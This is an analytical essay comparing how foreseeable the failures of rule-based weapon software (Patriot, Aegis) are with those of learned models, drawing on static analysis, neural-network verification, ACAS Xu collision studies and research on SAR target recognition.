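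One of the last alarms pointed to a real but minor fault. The program added two constants and stored the result, 3,090,427,953, in a variable that could hold at most 2,147,483,647. Most compilers would have handled this as the programmer intended, but the language standard did not guarantee it. The engineers identified a simple correction. The main benefit of the inspection was knowing that the program had no worse errors of the same class.

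The guarantee depends on the information engineers give the analyser about the outside world. Delmas and Souyris explain in a companion paper, *Astrée*, that they entered the range of every input and the maximum number of cycles the program could run. A similar analyser would have raised an alarm before launch about the number that overflowed on Ariane 5 if engineers had entered that rocket's data, but not if they had entered Ariane 4's flight data.

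Patriot's clock fault would not have triggered Astrée's standard checks, because losing a little accuracy is not a run-time error. Airbus knew about the case, and Mauborgne's slides, *ASTRÉE*, cite the "Patriot issue" when explaining why Airbus wanted a tool that could handle rounding. Astrée also lets engineers add their own conditions. One could have required Patriot's two conversions of the same clock reading to agree within a thousandth of a second. The conversions drift apart by about 0.000000095 seconds per tick, so they would break this condition after about 17 minutes. With that condition, a sound analyser for Patriot's assembly code would have raised an alarm even if its users had assumed that no battery ran for more than eight hours. But somebody would first have had to think that the two conversions might disagree, and development of Astrée only began in 2001.

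Souyris and Delmas, engineers at Airbus, write that the absence of run-time errors is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe". Flight control programs also suit this method unusually well, because they repeat a fixed cycle of calculations. When Miné and Delmas later described an extension for programs whose parts run concurrently, industry was not yet using sound analysers on such software.

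### A proof compares a program with a model

On 5 October 1960, a new American early-warning radar in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Officials doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected off the rising moon, which its designers had not foreseen.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith used this incident to argue that proving a program "correct" does not guarantee that it will do what people want. Smith explains that designers begin with a model that leaves out parts of the world, then write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof shows that the program agrees with the specification, but not that the model fits the world. A proof of the 1960 software would probably not have mentioned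 the moon, because the model did not contain one. Smith therefore wanted his colleagues to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

Smith illustrated this with a program for splitting a number into two factors. Its specification is to find A and B so that A × B = C, for a given C. For 14, the user expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification. If the user forbids 1 as an answer, the program may return −1 and −14. He thought simulations have the same weakness, because their builders use the same kind of model. Only experience in the real setting tests whether the model is right.

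Smith wrote that researchers could prove programs of up to several hundred lines, which is out of date now that seL4, a far larger program, has been proved. But his main argument has held up, and Heiser, whose field is verified software, agrees that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect of it. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, goes further and writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". That is probably too strong, since Prokop attributed about one in six of the aerospace incidents she studied to ordinary programming mistakes.

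Engineers could prove that a program applies the invented anti-radiation rule correctly to every possible track, but the proof would not reveal a flaw in the rule itself. It would guarantee that the program classifies the friendly fighter, descending at 12° and 270 metres a second, as a missile every time. A program without errors would likewise have applied Patriot's "very broad" criteria exactly as written.

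Engineers could more usefully try to prove, for example, that no friendly jet following the published approach procedures meets all four conditions. Suppose the procedures allow jets to fly straight towards the radar at 5,000 metres, at up to 280 metres a second and descending at up to 15°. The proof would fail at once, and a computer could return the 12° descent as a counterexample. The engineers could also check whether a different speed threshold would solve the problem. It would have to be at least 280 metres a second to spare the jets, but if a missile that has burned its fuel can arrive on the same path at 260 metres a second, no speed threshold will separate the two. Commanders would then know before the war that they needed another safeguard.

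Smith accepted that attempts at proof often expose careless thinking about the model. Here the attempt works because somebody has added the approach procedures to the model. The same attempt would give no warning about a damaged jet descending more steeply than the procedures allow.

### Who can read weapon code?

The contractor that writes a weapon's software can read all of it, and so can some government engineers, such as those at the Patriot Project Office, and independent checkers hired by the armed forces. ExecutiveBiz's *Northrop to Test USAF Hardware, Software for Nuclear Safety Compliance* reports that the Air Force gave Northrop Grumman a $99.1 million contract for work, including cross-checks, on the Minuteman III nuclear missile. Everyone on an Air Force cross-check team must sign a nondisclosure agreement covering the team's requirements and methods. Outside auditors usually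 get access only after something has gone wrong, as GAO's did after Dhahran.

The units that use the weapons seldom see the code. When the Patriot battalion in Kuwait saw false missiles on its screens, it had to ask Raytheon's representative for an explanation. Access to a million lines of assembly language would hardly have helped its officers in the few weeks before the invasion. They needed practical conclusions, such as how often to restart the computer or which friendly aircraft the software might mistake for missiles.

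Armed forces have a good reason to keep weapon code secret, since an enemy who knew a classification threshold could design a missile to stay below it. The code and proofs of seL4, by contrast, are public, so anybody can check them. But armed forces can share some of a weapon's criteria with allies without releasing its code. For example, the Army could have given the planners of the approach procedures for Kuwait a few speeds, heights and angles from Patriot's criteria.

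The table below leaves out any faults that reviewers removed from Patriot and Aegis before delivery, because such corrections rarely become public. For the faults that did cause harm, the known warnings came from people who had tested or used the weapons or studied how crews would use them.

| Case | What produced the warning | Who held it | Acted on in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonrise alarm, 1960 | No known warning | Nobody | No |
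| Aegis altitude display, 1988 | Expert dissent in the 1970s | Jaffe and managers at RCA | No |
| Aegis track numbers, 1988 | General knowledge of duplicate numbers | Navy | Partly: a procedure that Aegis did not enforce |
| Patriot clock, 1991 | Field data from Israel | Patriot Project Office | No: the correction arrived a day late |
| Patriot automatic mode, 2003 | Expert dissent in 1992 | Hawley and Army air defence staff | No |
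| Patriot missile criteria, 2003 | Operational tests | Army testers and programme staff | No |
| IFF failures, 2003 | Exercises from 1988 onwards | Armed forces | No |
| False Patriot tracks, 2003 | Use in Kuwait and Jordan | Crews, commanders and Raytheon | No |
| IFF on the Gettysburg, 2024 | Use at sea | Some of the crew | No |
| Little Bird helicopter | Staged attack in 2013 | DARPA and Boeing | Yes: rebuilt with seL4 |
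| Airbus flight control program | Static analysis | Airbus engineers | Correction identified for a minor fault |
| US nuclear weapon software | Independent code reading and tests | Air Force and its checkers | Results not public |

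## How much harder is it to foresee what a learned model will do?

Tests and operational use can expose faults in a learned model, as they did in Patriot and Aegis. The model's obvious disadvantage is that nobody can read its decision rule, which matters if reading it would reveal something that testing misses. Training may also create faults that written rules do not have.

The *predictability gap* is the difference between the share of a rule-based weapon's failures that people foresee before use and the share they foresee for a learned weapon. Suppose a rule-based weapon has ten faults that would cause failures in service, and engineers identify four of them beforehand. A learned weapon doing the same job has five such faults, and engineers identify one. The shares are 40% and 20%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. However, the rule-based weapon has six unforeseen faults and the learned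 one has four. The gap measures how much warning people get, so a weapon whose failures are harder to foresee can still fail less often.

A single figure would hide large differences between the causes of surprise, so it helps to compare them one by one.

| Cause of surprise | Written rules | Learned model | Harder to foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong requirements | A reader can compare thresholds with real flights | Training data contain part of the requirement | Learned model |
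| Unfamiliar conditions | A reader can work out the output, right or wrong | Engineers must run the model to find out | Learned model |
| Coding errors | Can occur throughout a large program | Mostly in the code around the model | About the same |
| Tiny input changes | Matter only near a threshold | Can matter near many ordinary inputs | Learned model, above all with images |
| Behaviour between tested points | Jumps at thresholds and may depend on running time | Jumps in places nobody has listed, but proofs can cover small networks | Depends on the size of the model |
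| Interaction with other systems | Parts that work alone can fail together | The same, and retraining can change any output | Learned model, slightly |

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The builders of a learned model still have to decide what they want it to do. If they never think of fast jets descending towards the battery, the training data may contain none, and a learned version of the invented anti-radiation rule could misclassify those jets just as the written rule does.

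Someone who knew the flight procedures could catch the mistake by reading the thresholds in the written rule. With the learned model, they could count the descending jets in the training tracks. A count of zero would be a useful warning, but they could not predict the model's decision from it.

Training can also produce a rule that nobody asked for. Armed forces want software that can recognise vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which show the ground in detail by day or night and in any weather. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) examined ATRNet-STAR, a collection of SAR images showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. With the vehicle removed from the image, accuracy was still 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

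The network could identify the vehicle from the background, a shortcut that stops working when the vehicle moves to a new place. When the test pictures came from a different scene, removing the background raised accuracy by 8 percentage points.

An engineer writing rules to recognise a truck would be unlikely to include the brightness of the ground beside it, and a reviewer would notice if one did. A learned model is clearly worse in this respect. But the shortcut was foreseeable, since anyone with the pictures could blank out the vehicles and test for it. It had also been partly foreseen. The ATRNet-STAR paper had criticised an older collection, MSTAR, because all its vehicles stood in one grass field and the background was linked to the target. The paper's own collection was larger and more varied, but it had the same problem.

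### Conditions missing from the training data

Networks now score about 99% on MSTAR's standard test. The review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that accuracy often falls when the viewing angle, the sensor settings or the vehicle's configuration change. Even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. Camouflage and partial obstruction also change the vehicle's radar image.

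*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* measured the effect of one such change, in the angle at which the radar points down at the ground. The researchers trained networks on 14 sets of angles, kept the amount of training data the same, and repeated each run three times. They tested each network on every angle left out of its training set. Accuracy depended on how far the test angle was from the nearest training angle, and the number of training angles did not matter.

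A commander could use that result to judge when to trust a model less. If, hypothetically, the training pictures were taken at angles of 20° and 50°, a flight that views the target at 35° would be midway between them, the farthest it could be from the training data within that range. The commander would know to trust the model less on that flight, but not which vehicles it will get wrong. In Holland Michel's terms, this improves technical predictability more than it helps people anticipate specific actions.

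Written rules also fail in unfamiliar conditions, as Patriot's did when batteries ran for days in the desert. But people can work out what a written rule will do with an unfamiliar input by reading it. The invented rule will classify an object diving at 2,000 metres a second as a missile if the other three conditions hold, even if nobody imagined that speed when writing it. If a learned model's training tracks stopped at 1,000 metres a second, engineers would have to run it on faster tracks to find out how it classifies them. That test is easy once somebody thinks of the case, but thinking of it is often the hard part with both kinds of software.

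For some tasks, comparing learned models with hand-coded rules is also a little artificial. Engineers can write a rule about speed and height, but they would struggle to write rules that tell 40 vehicles apart in a radar picture. For that task, the realistic alternative to a learned model may be a human analyst.

### The code around the model

A neural network, the most common kind of learned model in this research, carries out a long series of simple calculations. The program that runs them is short and repetitive, so it has fewer places for a coding mistake than a large set of special cases. But adding a neural network to a weapon would leave most of its software the same. A learned classifier would not have helped at Dhahran, because the clock error kept Patriot from tracking the Scud. It also would not have stopped Aegis from reassigning a track number while sailors were still using it.

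Connections with other equipment can cause errors in both hand-coded and learned software. If a new radar version measures height slightly differently, a hand-written threshold and a learned model will both receive inputs that their builders did not expect. On the Gettysburg, a classifier that relied on IFF replies would have performed worse when those replies were missing, whether engineers had coded it by hand or trained it.

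Correcting a learned model can have less predictable effects than correcting a hand-written rule. If an engineer raises the invented rule's speed threshold from 250 to 400 metres a second, only tracks between those speeds can change class. Retraining adjusts the model's internal numbers together, so an answer that was right before may become wrong in a situation unrelated to the correction. Testers then have to repeat their old tests as well as run new ones. Corrections to hand-written software can also introduce errors elsewhere, as when programmers improved Patriot's clock conversion in only some places, but a reviewer can at least search for the lines that changed.

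### Small changes that flip the answer

A written rule's output changes abruptly at a threshold, but the invented rule has only four thresholds. An engineer can list them and warn crews about tracks near one.

A network that reads a picture of 128 by 128 pixels takes 16,384 input values, and no such list exists for it. Researchers call an input "adversarial" if somebody has altered it, often slightly, to make a model give the wrong answer. Avin and Amadae wrote in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (2019) that researchers had studied this weakness for years without finding a robust solution.

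The attack can also use physical objects placed around the target. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulated an attack on radar target recognition using corner reflectors, which send a strong echo back to the radar. A computer chose the positions and angles of four reflectors around a 2S1, a Soviet-designed self-propelled howitzer. On average, they fooled the recognition models 72.9% of the time in the images used to choose the arrangement and 71.0% of the time in other test images. The similar rates show that the arrangement also worked on images it was not fitted to. Both rates come from a simulation of one type of vehicle, so success rates on the battlefield could differ.

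Builders can train a network to resist small changes to its input and then try to prove that it does. The best current figures come from an annual contest between programs that check neural networks, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). One of the networks sorts small photographs into ten classes and is right 83.5% of the time. For 66.0% of the photographs, a checking program could prove that the answer stays right if every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. The program ran out of time on another 6.6%. The network classifies the remaining 11% or so correctly, but some change within that limit produces a wrong answer.

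Training a network to withstand larger changes makes it less accurate. Another network, trained to withstand changes four times as large, classified only 57.2% of the photographs correctly, and the program could prove 35.5% to be safe.

Enemies exploit written rules too, for example by using chaff. The defender is still better off with a simple rule, because anyone who has read it can work out which inputs would make it fail.

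### Running millions of cases

Engineers can run a trained model on a huge number of simulated cases. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes a simulator that produced 21,600 radar pictures in under ten minutes on one graphics card. Under the 3/*n* rule, engineers need three million error-free trials to show a failure rate below one in a million. At that speed, the simulator could produce the pictures for those trials in about 23 hours.

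Engineers can also run written rules through a simulator, so this is only partly an advantage of learned models. A more distinctive advantage is that many learned classifiers judge each picture without any record of earlier ones, so engineers don't need to test whether the model gets less accurate after a hundred hours of running, as Patriot's computer did. The advantage disappears if the model has a memory, or if the surrounding software accumulates errors that change the model's inputs.

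The simulated pictures also have to resemble real ones. The Salsa paper explains that even a slow, accurate simulator covers only part of the range of real measurements, and that an oversimplified one may cover none of it. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that models trained on simulated pictures do not generalise well to real ones. This mismatch also weakens tests, because a fault that depends on something the simulator leaves out will not appear however long the simulation runs.

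### Asking the same question again

Large language models can give different answers to the same question because they usually choose their words partly at random. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently 18 such models answer questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants.

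The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right on 97% of independent tries will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. Still, a reader who saw only the single-try scores would have expected the models to be more dependable.

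The models rarely lacked the ability altogether, since all five got at least one of several tries right in every group. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where more reasoning time helped much less than it did with text.

We can infer little from these results about how often a weapon's classifier would fail. A trained classifier is usually deterministic, so its answers should vary little between repeated tries on the same picture. They could still vary between similar pictures, and the study does suggest that a correct answer on one picture is weak evidence about a slightly different one. But the study's percentages do not apply to radar. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong, which made the test harder than a random sample of easy questions. A weapon classifier also has a much narrower task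 and may have been trained on many thousands of examples of it.

The test also doesn't include a comparison with written rules, because hardly anyone could write a conventional program that answers such varied questions. The test would be more relevant to a weapon that used a general model to interpret camera images or write targeting advice.

### ACAS Xu: from a table to neural networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, allows a more direct comparison because engineers have built nearly the same logic in both forms. It advises an aircraft when to turn to avoid another one. Its seven inputs are the distance between the two aircraft, two angles, each aircraft's speed, the time until they reach the same height, and the previous advice. Its output is either "clear of conflict" or advice to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

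In the original version, engineers wrote a mathematical model of aircraft encounters, and a computer calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. The table is not strictly hand-coded logic, because nobody wrote the entries by hand, but anyone with access can look up an entry and know what the system will advise. However, the table took up more than 2 gigabytes. If each entry needed four bytes, a person reading one entry a second would take about 16 years to read them all.

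That was also too much memory for certified aircraft computers, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Together they needed less than 3 megabytes. They could sometimes do better than the table because they give smooth scores between its entries. Designers had previously checked such systems with 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out a bad answer between the tested points.

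*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) therefore presents a program that searches for bad answers mathematically. Each network has 300 nodes. A node adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. If we knew which nodes were outputting zero, we would be left with linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve easily. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 91 digits.

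Reluplex avoids trying them all. It starts with a rough solution, repairs the nodes whose values do not fit, and splits the problem into two cases only when repeated repairs fail. After it had split on about a tenth of the nodes, the limits it had calculated often settled the rest. To test a requirement, the program looks for an input in the chosen range that breaks it. If it proves that none exists, the requirement holds throughout that range.

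Katz and colleagues tested ten requirements.

| Requirement | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never ranks as the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two requirements) | 42 each | Proved for all |
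| Intruder close and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large difference in height: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Large difference in height, after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |
| Three other requirements for consistent advice | 1 each | Proved |

The two failures had different causes. In the "weak left" case, the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to imitate. The engineers had already seen this in simulations, the search confirmed it, and they planned to correct it by retraining the network. They had foreseen a specific fault in a learned model before anyone used the model.

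The 35 failures of the other requirement led to no correction. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is far away. The researchers say this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. If so, the error was in the requirement.

They also tested whether small changes in the inputs could alter the advice in five arbitrary situations. A small change was enough in two of them, but in the other three no change up to the largest size they tried altered the advice. Engineers can therefore find where small changes alter the answer of a network with only a few inputs, but this is much harder for a network that reads pictures.

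### Correct answers that still led to collisions

Reluplex checked one answer at a time, but a flight involves many answers, and each one changes the aircraft's position and so affects the next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the networks would keep two aircraft apart over a whole encounter. They made the task easy by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They counted a collision whenever the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same height.

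They worked backwards from every possible collision, calculating where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and keeping the positions from which the networks' advice would lead to the collision. They repeated this step until they reached a starting position outside the system's range. To make this manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid. They then replayed each suspicious flight with the original networks. They found real collisions within about a minute.

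In one of them, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder approaching from behind, and the networks advised a turn back into that path.

Random simulation was much less effective. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same height, each batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the height difference was changing, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. A tester who ran just one such batch would have had a 93% chance of seeing no collisions. The tester could then have correctly said that collisions were rarer than one in 500,000 under random conditions, but would not have known which flights to avoid.

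This evidence alone doesn't show whether the networks or the table caused these collisions, because Bak and Tran did not put the table through the same test. Some of the causes look like requirements errors that a table could share. In one case the aircraft was slow, and the system began giving advice too late. The researchers suggested a longer range or an extra option that tells the aircraft not to turn. In another case the advice switched sides just as an input angle jumped from −180° to +180°, which are the same direction, and they suspected that the jump was the cause.

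Bak and Tran proved that no collision would occur under narrower conditions, in which the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second and the system rounded its inputs to a grid. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 964 feet a second, they found a collision again. An operator could turn such a result into an exact rule about when to use the system, and nobody had such a rule for Patriot in 2003.

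### What verification can handle now

Programs that check neural networks have improved a lot since 2017. Reluplex needed about 50 hours for one of its ten requirements and did not finish five of the checks. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues gave each program at most 116 seconds per check. Three programs completed all 186 ACAS Xu checks, proving that the requirement held in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47. Engineers can now change a network of this size and check it again the same day.

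Engineers can also keep the table's entries for the cases the network gets wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS Xu, comparing the network's answer with the original table at every grid point. The best designs agreed with the table on at least 97% of the data, and a small extra table supplied the right answer for the rest, so the combination matched the original at every grid point. For the system that advises turns, the combination was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table.

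This guarantee covers the grid points, and any error in the original table stays in the combined system. The full versions of the collision-avoidance logic also cover up to 10,000 times as many situations as the simplified ones. Even so, when a task has few inputs and a complete table of right answers, engineers can remove nearly all the uncertainty that training adds.

Image networks remain much harder to check. One network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but its requirements concern small changes to one or more pixels. Another set of checks tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. An object detector in the competition reads images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The winning program solved 63% of a set of 60 deliberately difficult checks on image classifiers.

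A proof about tiny pixel changes would not have exposed the background shortcut in the radar pictures. To expose it, someone would have to express "the same vehicle in a different field" as a mathematical range of inputs. Smith objected that a proof of an ordinary program covers only what people put into the model of the world, and the same limit applies here.

Checking programs can be wrong. In the competition's main track, the winner gave one incorrect or unsupported answer, the fourth-place program gave 94 and an unfinished newcomer gave 955. Differences in how computers round numbers can also change a network's answer when it is very close to a boundary, so the organisers had to specify a single software version for judging counterexamples. An armed force that proved something about a network on one computer would have to make sure that the weapon's computer gives the same results.

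### Has anyone measured the gap for weapons?

Nobody appears to have measured how much harder it is to predict a learned model than hand-coded logic. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues argue from how the systems work that the difference is large. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, suggests in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that states may have to set thresholds of trustworthiness for military AI and measure systems against them. Such thresholds would be more useful if states measured hand-coded logic in the same way.

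The measurement would need many failures. Suppose people foresee 50% of failures in rule-based weapons and 30% in learned ones. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers need roughly

*n* = 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

failures of each kind. If the true difference were 50% against 40%, they would need about 380. The researchers would also have to include faults that engineers found and corrected before delivery, since those are the best examples of foresight. Contractors seldom publish them.

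An armed force could test this without waiting for accidents by giving analysts a rule-based classifier and a learned one for the same task, with equal time to study each and full access to both. The analysts would write down which kinds of track they expect each classifier to misclassify. The force would then run both classifiers on recordings from real operations that the analysts had not seen, and count how many of the errors they had predicted. It would also have to count the predicted errors that did not occur, because otherwise an analyst who predicted every conceivable error would appear to have foreseen everything.

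The ACAS Xu work comes closest to such a test. Katz and colleagues wrote down ten expectations and obtained 166 definite answers about whether the networks met them. The networks behaved as expected in 130 cases, or 78%, and one badly chosen requirement accounted for 35 of the 36 exceptions. They reported results only for the networks, so there is no matching figure for the table.

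## Do the Patriot and Aegis cases show that the gap is small?

The Patriot and Aegis failures suggest an argument that learned weapons would be hardly less predictable than rule-based ones:

1. Faults in the hand-coded logic went unnoticed until combat exposed them.
2. Engineers could read the rules, but this made no practical difference.
3. Learned models fail mostly for the same reasons.
4. The predictability gap is therefore small.

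The argument fails in this form because people had noticed several of the faults before they did harm. A more convincing version is that most of the useful warnings came from tests and from crews using the weapons, and people can learn about a learned model in the same ways. How far this narrows the gap depends on the kind of learned model and who is trying to predict it.

### Had nobody noticed the faults?

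The gap can't be larger than the share of a rule-based weapon's failures that people foresee. If they foresee 10%, the gap is at most 10 percentage points, even if they foresee none of the learned weapon's failures. So if the Patriot and Aegis faults had all gone unnoticed, hardly any evidence about learned models would be needed to argue that the gap is small.

Seven faults are known or suspected to have contributed to the failures: Patriot's clock, its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, the IFF trouble of 2003, the false missile tracks, Aegis's reassigned track numbers, its altitude display, and the IFF trouble on the Gettysburg. For four of these (the clock, the false tracks and both cases of IFF trouble), somebody had identified the specific problem before the harm occurred. The evidence that somebody had also identified the altitude display problem is Jaffe's recollection decades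 later. For the missile criteria and the track numbers, the evidence shows only that people knew of a more general danger. Four in seven is 57%, so the gap could still be large.

But three of those four warnings came from units that had already deployed for the fighting. Only the IFF problem of 2003 had shown up in peacetime exercises. If warnings from deployed units do not count, people foresaw one fault in seven, so the gap could be at most 14%.

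Neither figure is a reliable rate. Even in a random sample, four out of seven would be compatible with a true share of about 18% to 90%. These seven became public through accidents, so they are not a random sample. Nobody appears to have published a comparable list for learned weapons.

How people found the faults is more informative than how many they found. Crews in Kuwait saw nonexistent missiles on their screens, and would have seen them just as easily if a learned model had produced them. People also discovered the clock error and the IFF problems without reading the hand-coded rules.

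### What reading the code was good for

Studying only the faults that reached combat makes code review look worse than it is. Suppose a program has 100 serious faults, and reviewers remove 90 of them before delivery. A historian who studies only the remaining ten will find none that code review caught, although it caught 90 of the 100. Nobody outside the Patriot and Aegis programs can tell how closely they resembled this example. Someone who argues that the gap is small could reply that the builders of learned models also remove faults before delivery, by testing and retraining. That is fair, but the comparison then depends on unpublished figures for both kinds of software.

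At Dhahran, readable code helped engineers only after they had a symptom to explain. This fits Wood's argument that explanations mainly serve the people who design and repair a system, while soldiers need to predict what it will do. Alpha Battery's crew needed a maximum running time, which they could have followed without understanding the system's binary arithmetic.

Explanation and prediction are harder to separate than Wood suggests, though, because the crew's ability to predict the weapon depended on someone else being able to explain it. Engineers could have calculated the maximum running time from the eight-hour Israeli recordings because they knew that the error grew in proportion to time. If a learned tracker had become less accurate after eight hours, the engineers would have had to run it for longer and measure the result.

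Wood also warns that explanations of learned models can mislead. He cites a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which a model identified the animal in a photograph of a dog. One heat map marked the parts of the picture that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky. Another marked the evidence for a transverse flute, and the two maps looked remarkably similar. A soldier who saw either map would learn little about whether to trust the answer. A written threshold of 250 metres a second doesn't carry this risk, because it is the rule itself, not an explanation of it.

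Avin and Amadae argue that developers cannot scrutinise many learned behaviours as closely as rule-based systems. They were writing about nuclear command systems, where a patient enemy might search for an input that makes the software fail. The enemy does not always need to read the code to find one. They also describe "fuzzing", in which researchers feed a system many input combinations and look for failures. Fuzzing also works on hand-coded software, and both attackers and defenders can use it.

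Avin and Amadae's claim about scrutiny is compatible with the Patriot and Aegis record. Their claim is about how closely people can examine each kind of software, and the record shows that people got little warning even from code they could examine. An armed force that never looks for the conditions under which its rules go wrong gives up most of the advantage they describe.

### Warnings that nobody used

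The Army ignored warnings from its IFF exercises, but this does not show that Patriot was unpredictable, because the warnings meant the problem could be foreseen. The Army's failure to act does affect how useful readable rules are in practice.

Suppose people foresee 60% of a rule-based weapon's faults and 40% of a learned weapon's, a gap of 20 percentage points. The number of faults they correct in time also depends on how often they act on what they know.

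| Share of warnings acted on in time | Rule-based faults corrected | Learned faults corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 2 points |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| 90% | 54% | 36% | 18 points |

An organisation that ignores most warnings gets almost no benefit from readable rules, so a weapon with written rules will seem about as unpredictable to its crews as one with a learned model. The choice between the two matters more if the organisation starts acting on more of the warnings.

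The accidents can't show which row describes the American armed forces, because a fault that did harm is almost by definition one that nobody corrected in time.

### Would a learned model have failed in the same way?

Some of the causes lay outside the decision rules, so they are not evidence that written logic is unpredictable. The Tornado's IFF equipment probably lost power. A tactical director ordered launchers to ready without realising that one of them would fire. Investigators found that the Gettysburg's captain had enough information to hold his fire.

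They still matter for the comparison, because a learned classifier would have faced the same missing IFF replies and mistaken orders. Suppose half of a weapon's failures start outside its decision logic, and people foresee those equally well with either kind of software. A gap of 40 percentage points in the share of logic failures people foresee then becomes a gap of 20 points across all the weapon's failures.

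Hawley thinks that lessons from older systems "apply directly" to newer automation, and he criticises the attitude that better technology has made them irrelevant. His lessons are mostly about operators, who stop checking a machine that is usually right, lose practice, and struggle to work out what is happening when they suddenly have to step in. He has seen the same disregard for research on these problems in reports on accidents with automated flight controls and self-driving cars. His experience is good evidence that crews will misuse learned weapons in familiar ways, but much weaker evidence about how well engineers can foresee a learned classifier's mistakes.

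Simmons-Edler and colleagues contrast older weapons, which they say behave predictably, with learned ones, which they say are opaque, brittle in unfamiliar surroundings, and subject to drift, meaning that performance gets worse after deployment. Their example of a predictable older weapon is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that homes on radar signals, a far simpler task than Patriot's.

Patriot had versions of all three problems. Few people could have understood its million lines of code as a whole, Hawley called its algorithms brittle, and its clock error grew until the battery could not track a Scud. But the clock error could be calculated with a one-line formula. A learned model can become less accurate because the enemy has changed its vehicles or tactics, and nobody can calculate that decline from the model alone. Hand-coded rules can also become outdated, although an engineer who hears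 about the new tactics can at least check them against the rules' thresholds.

The cases provide very little evidence about weapons that keep learning after a crew activates them. Patriot and Aegis changed only when engineers delivered new software or crews changed the settings. Wood excludes weapons that learn during use from his argument because that learning can make them much less predictable. Even if Patriot is comparable to a classifier with fixed internal numbers, that is no reason to extend the comparison to a weapon whose numbers change during a mission.

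### Three explanations of the accidents

What we can infer about learned weapons from the old cases also depends on why the accidents happened. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, meaning that each failure quickly sets off the next. Such systems are also hard to manage because tight coupling requires central control, so that small mishaps don't spread, while complexity requires the conflicting approach of leaving decisions to people on the spot who understand what is happening.

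*Machine Failing* quotes Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped shape American policy on autonomous weapons, as saying that the 2003 Patriot shootdowns illustrate how "normal accidents" can happen in military systems. Hawley also uses Perrow's term for the shootdowns.

The loss of the F/A-18 fits the theory best. The standby order after the Tornado's loss loosened the coupling but created a new interaction, because an order to make the launchers ready could now lead to a missile being fired. The IFF trouble fits much less well, because exercises had exposed it years earlier.

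If Scharre's explanation is right, it matters little whether people can read the decision rule. A learned classifier connected to the same radars, launchers and headquarters would interact with them in similarly unexpected ways, and studying the classifier alone would not reveal those interactions. The classifier could also increase the risk by reacting to combinations of inputs that its users don't know about. Commanders would reduce the risk mainly by giving crews more time and connecting fewer systems.

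Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" are more optimistic, because some organisations have run complex and dangerous technology with very few accidents. Hawley's examples are air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. The people who work there stay wary and look for small errors before they grow. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot units did not meet this standard and that he did not expect them to reach it easily, since several of the successful organisations had to create subcultures that often put them at odds with their parent organisations.

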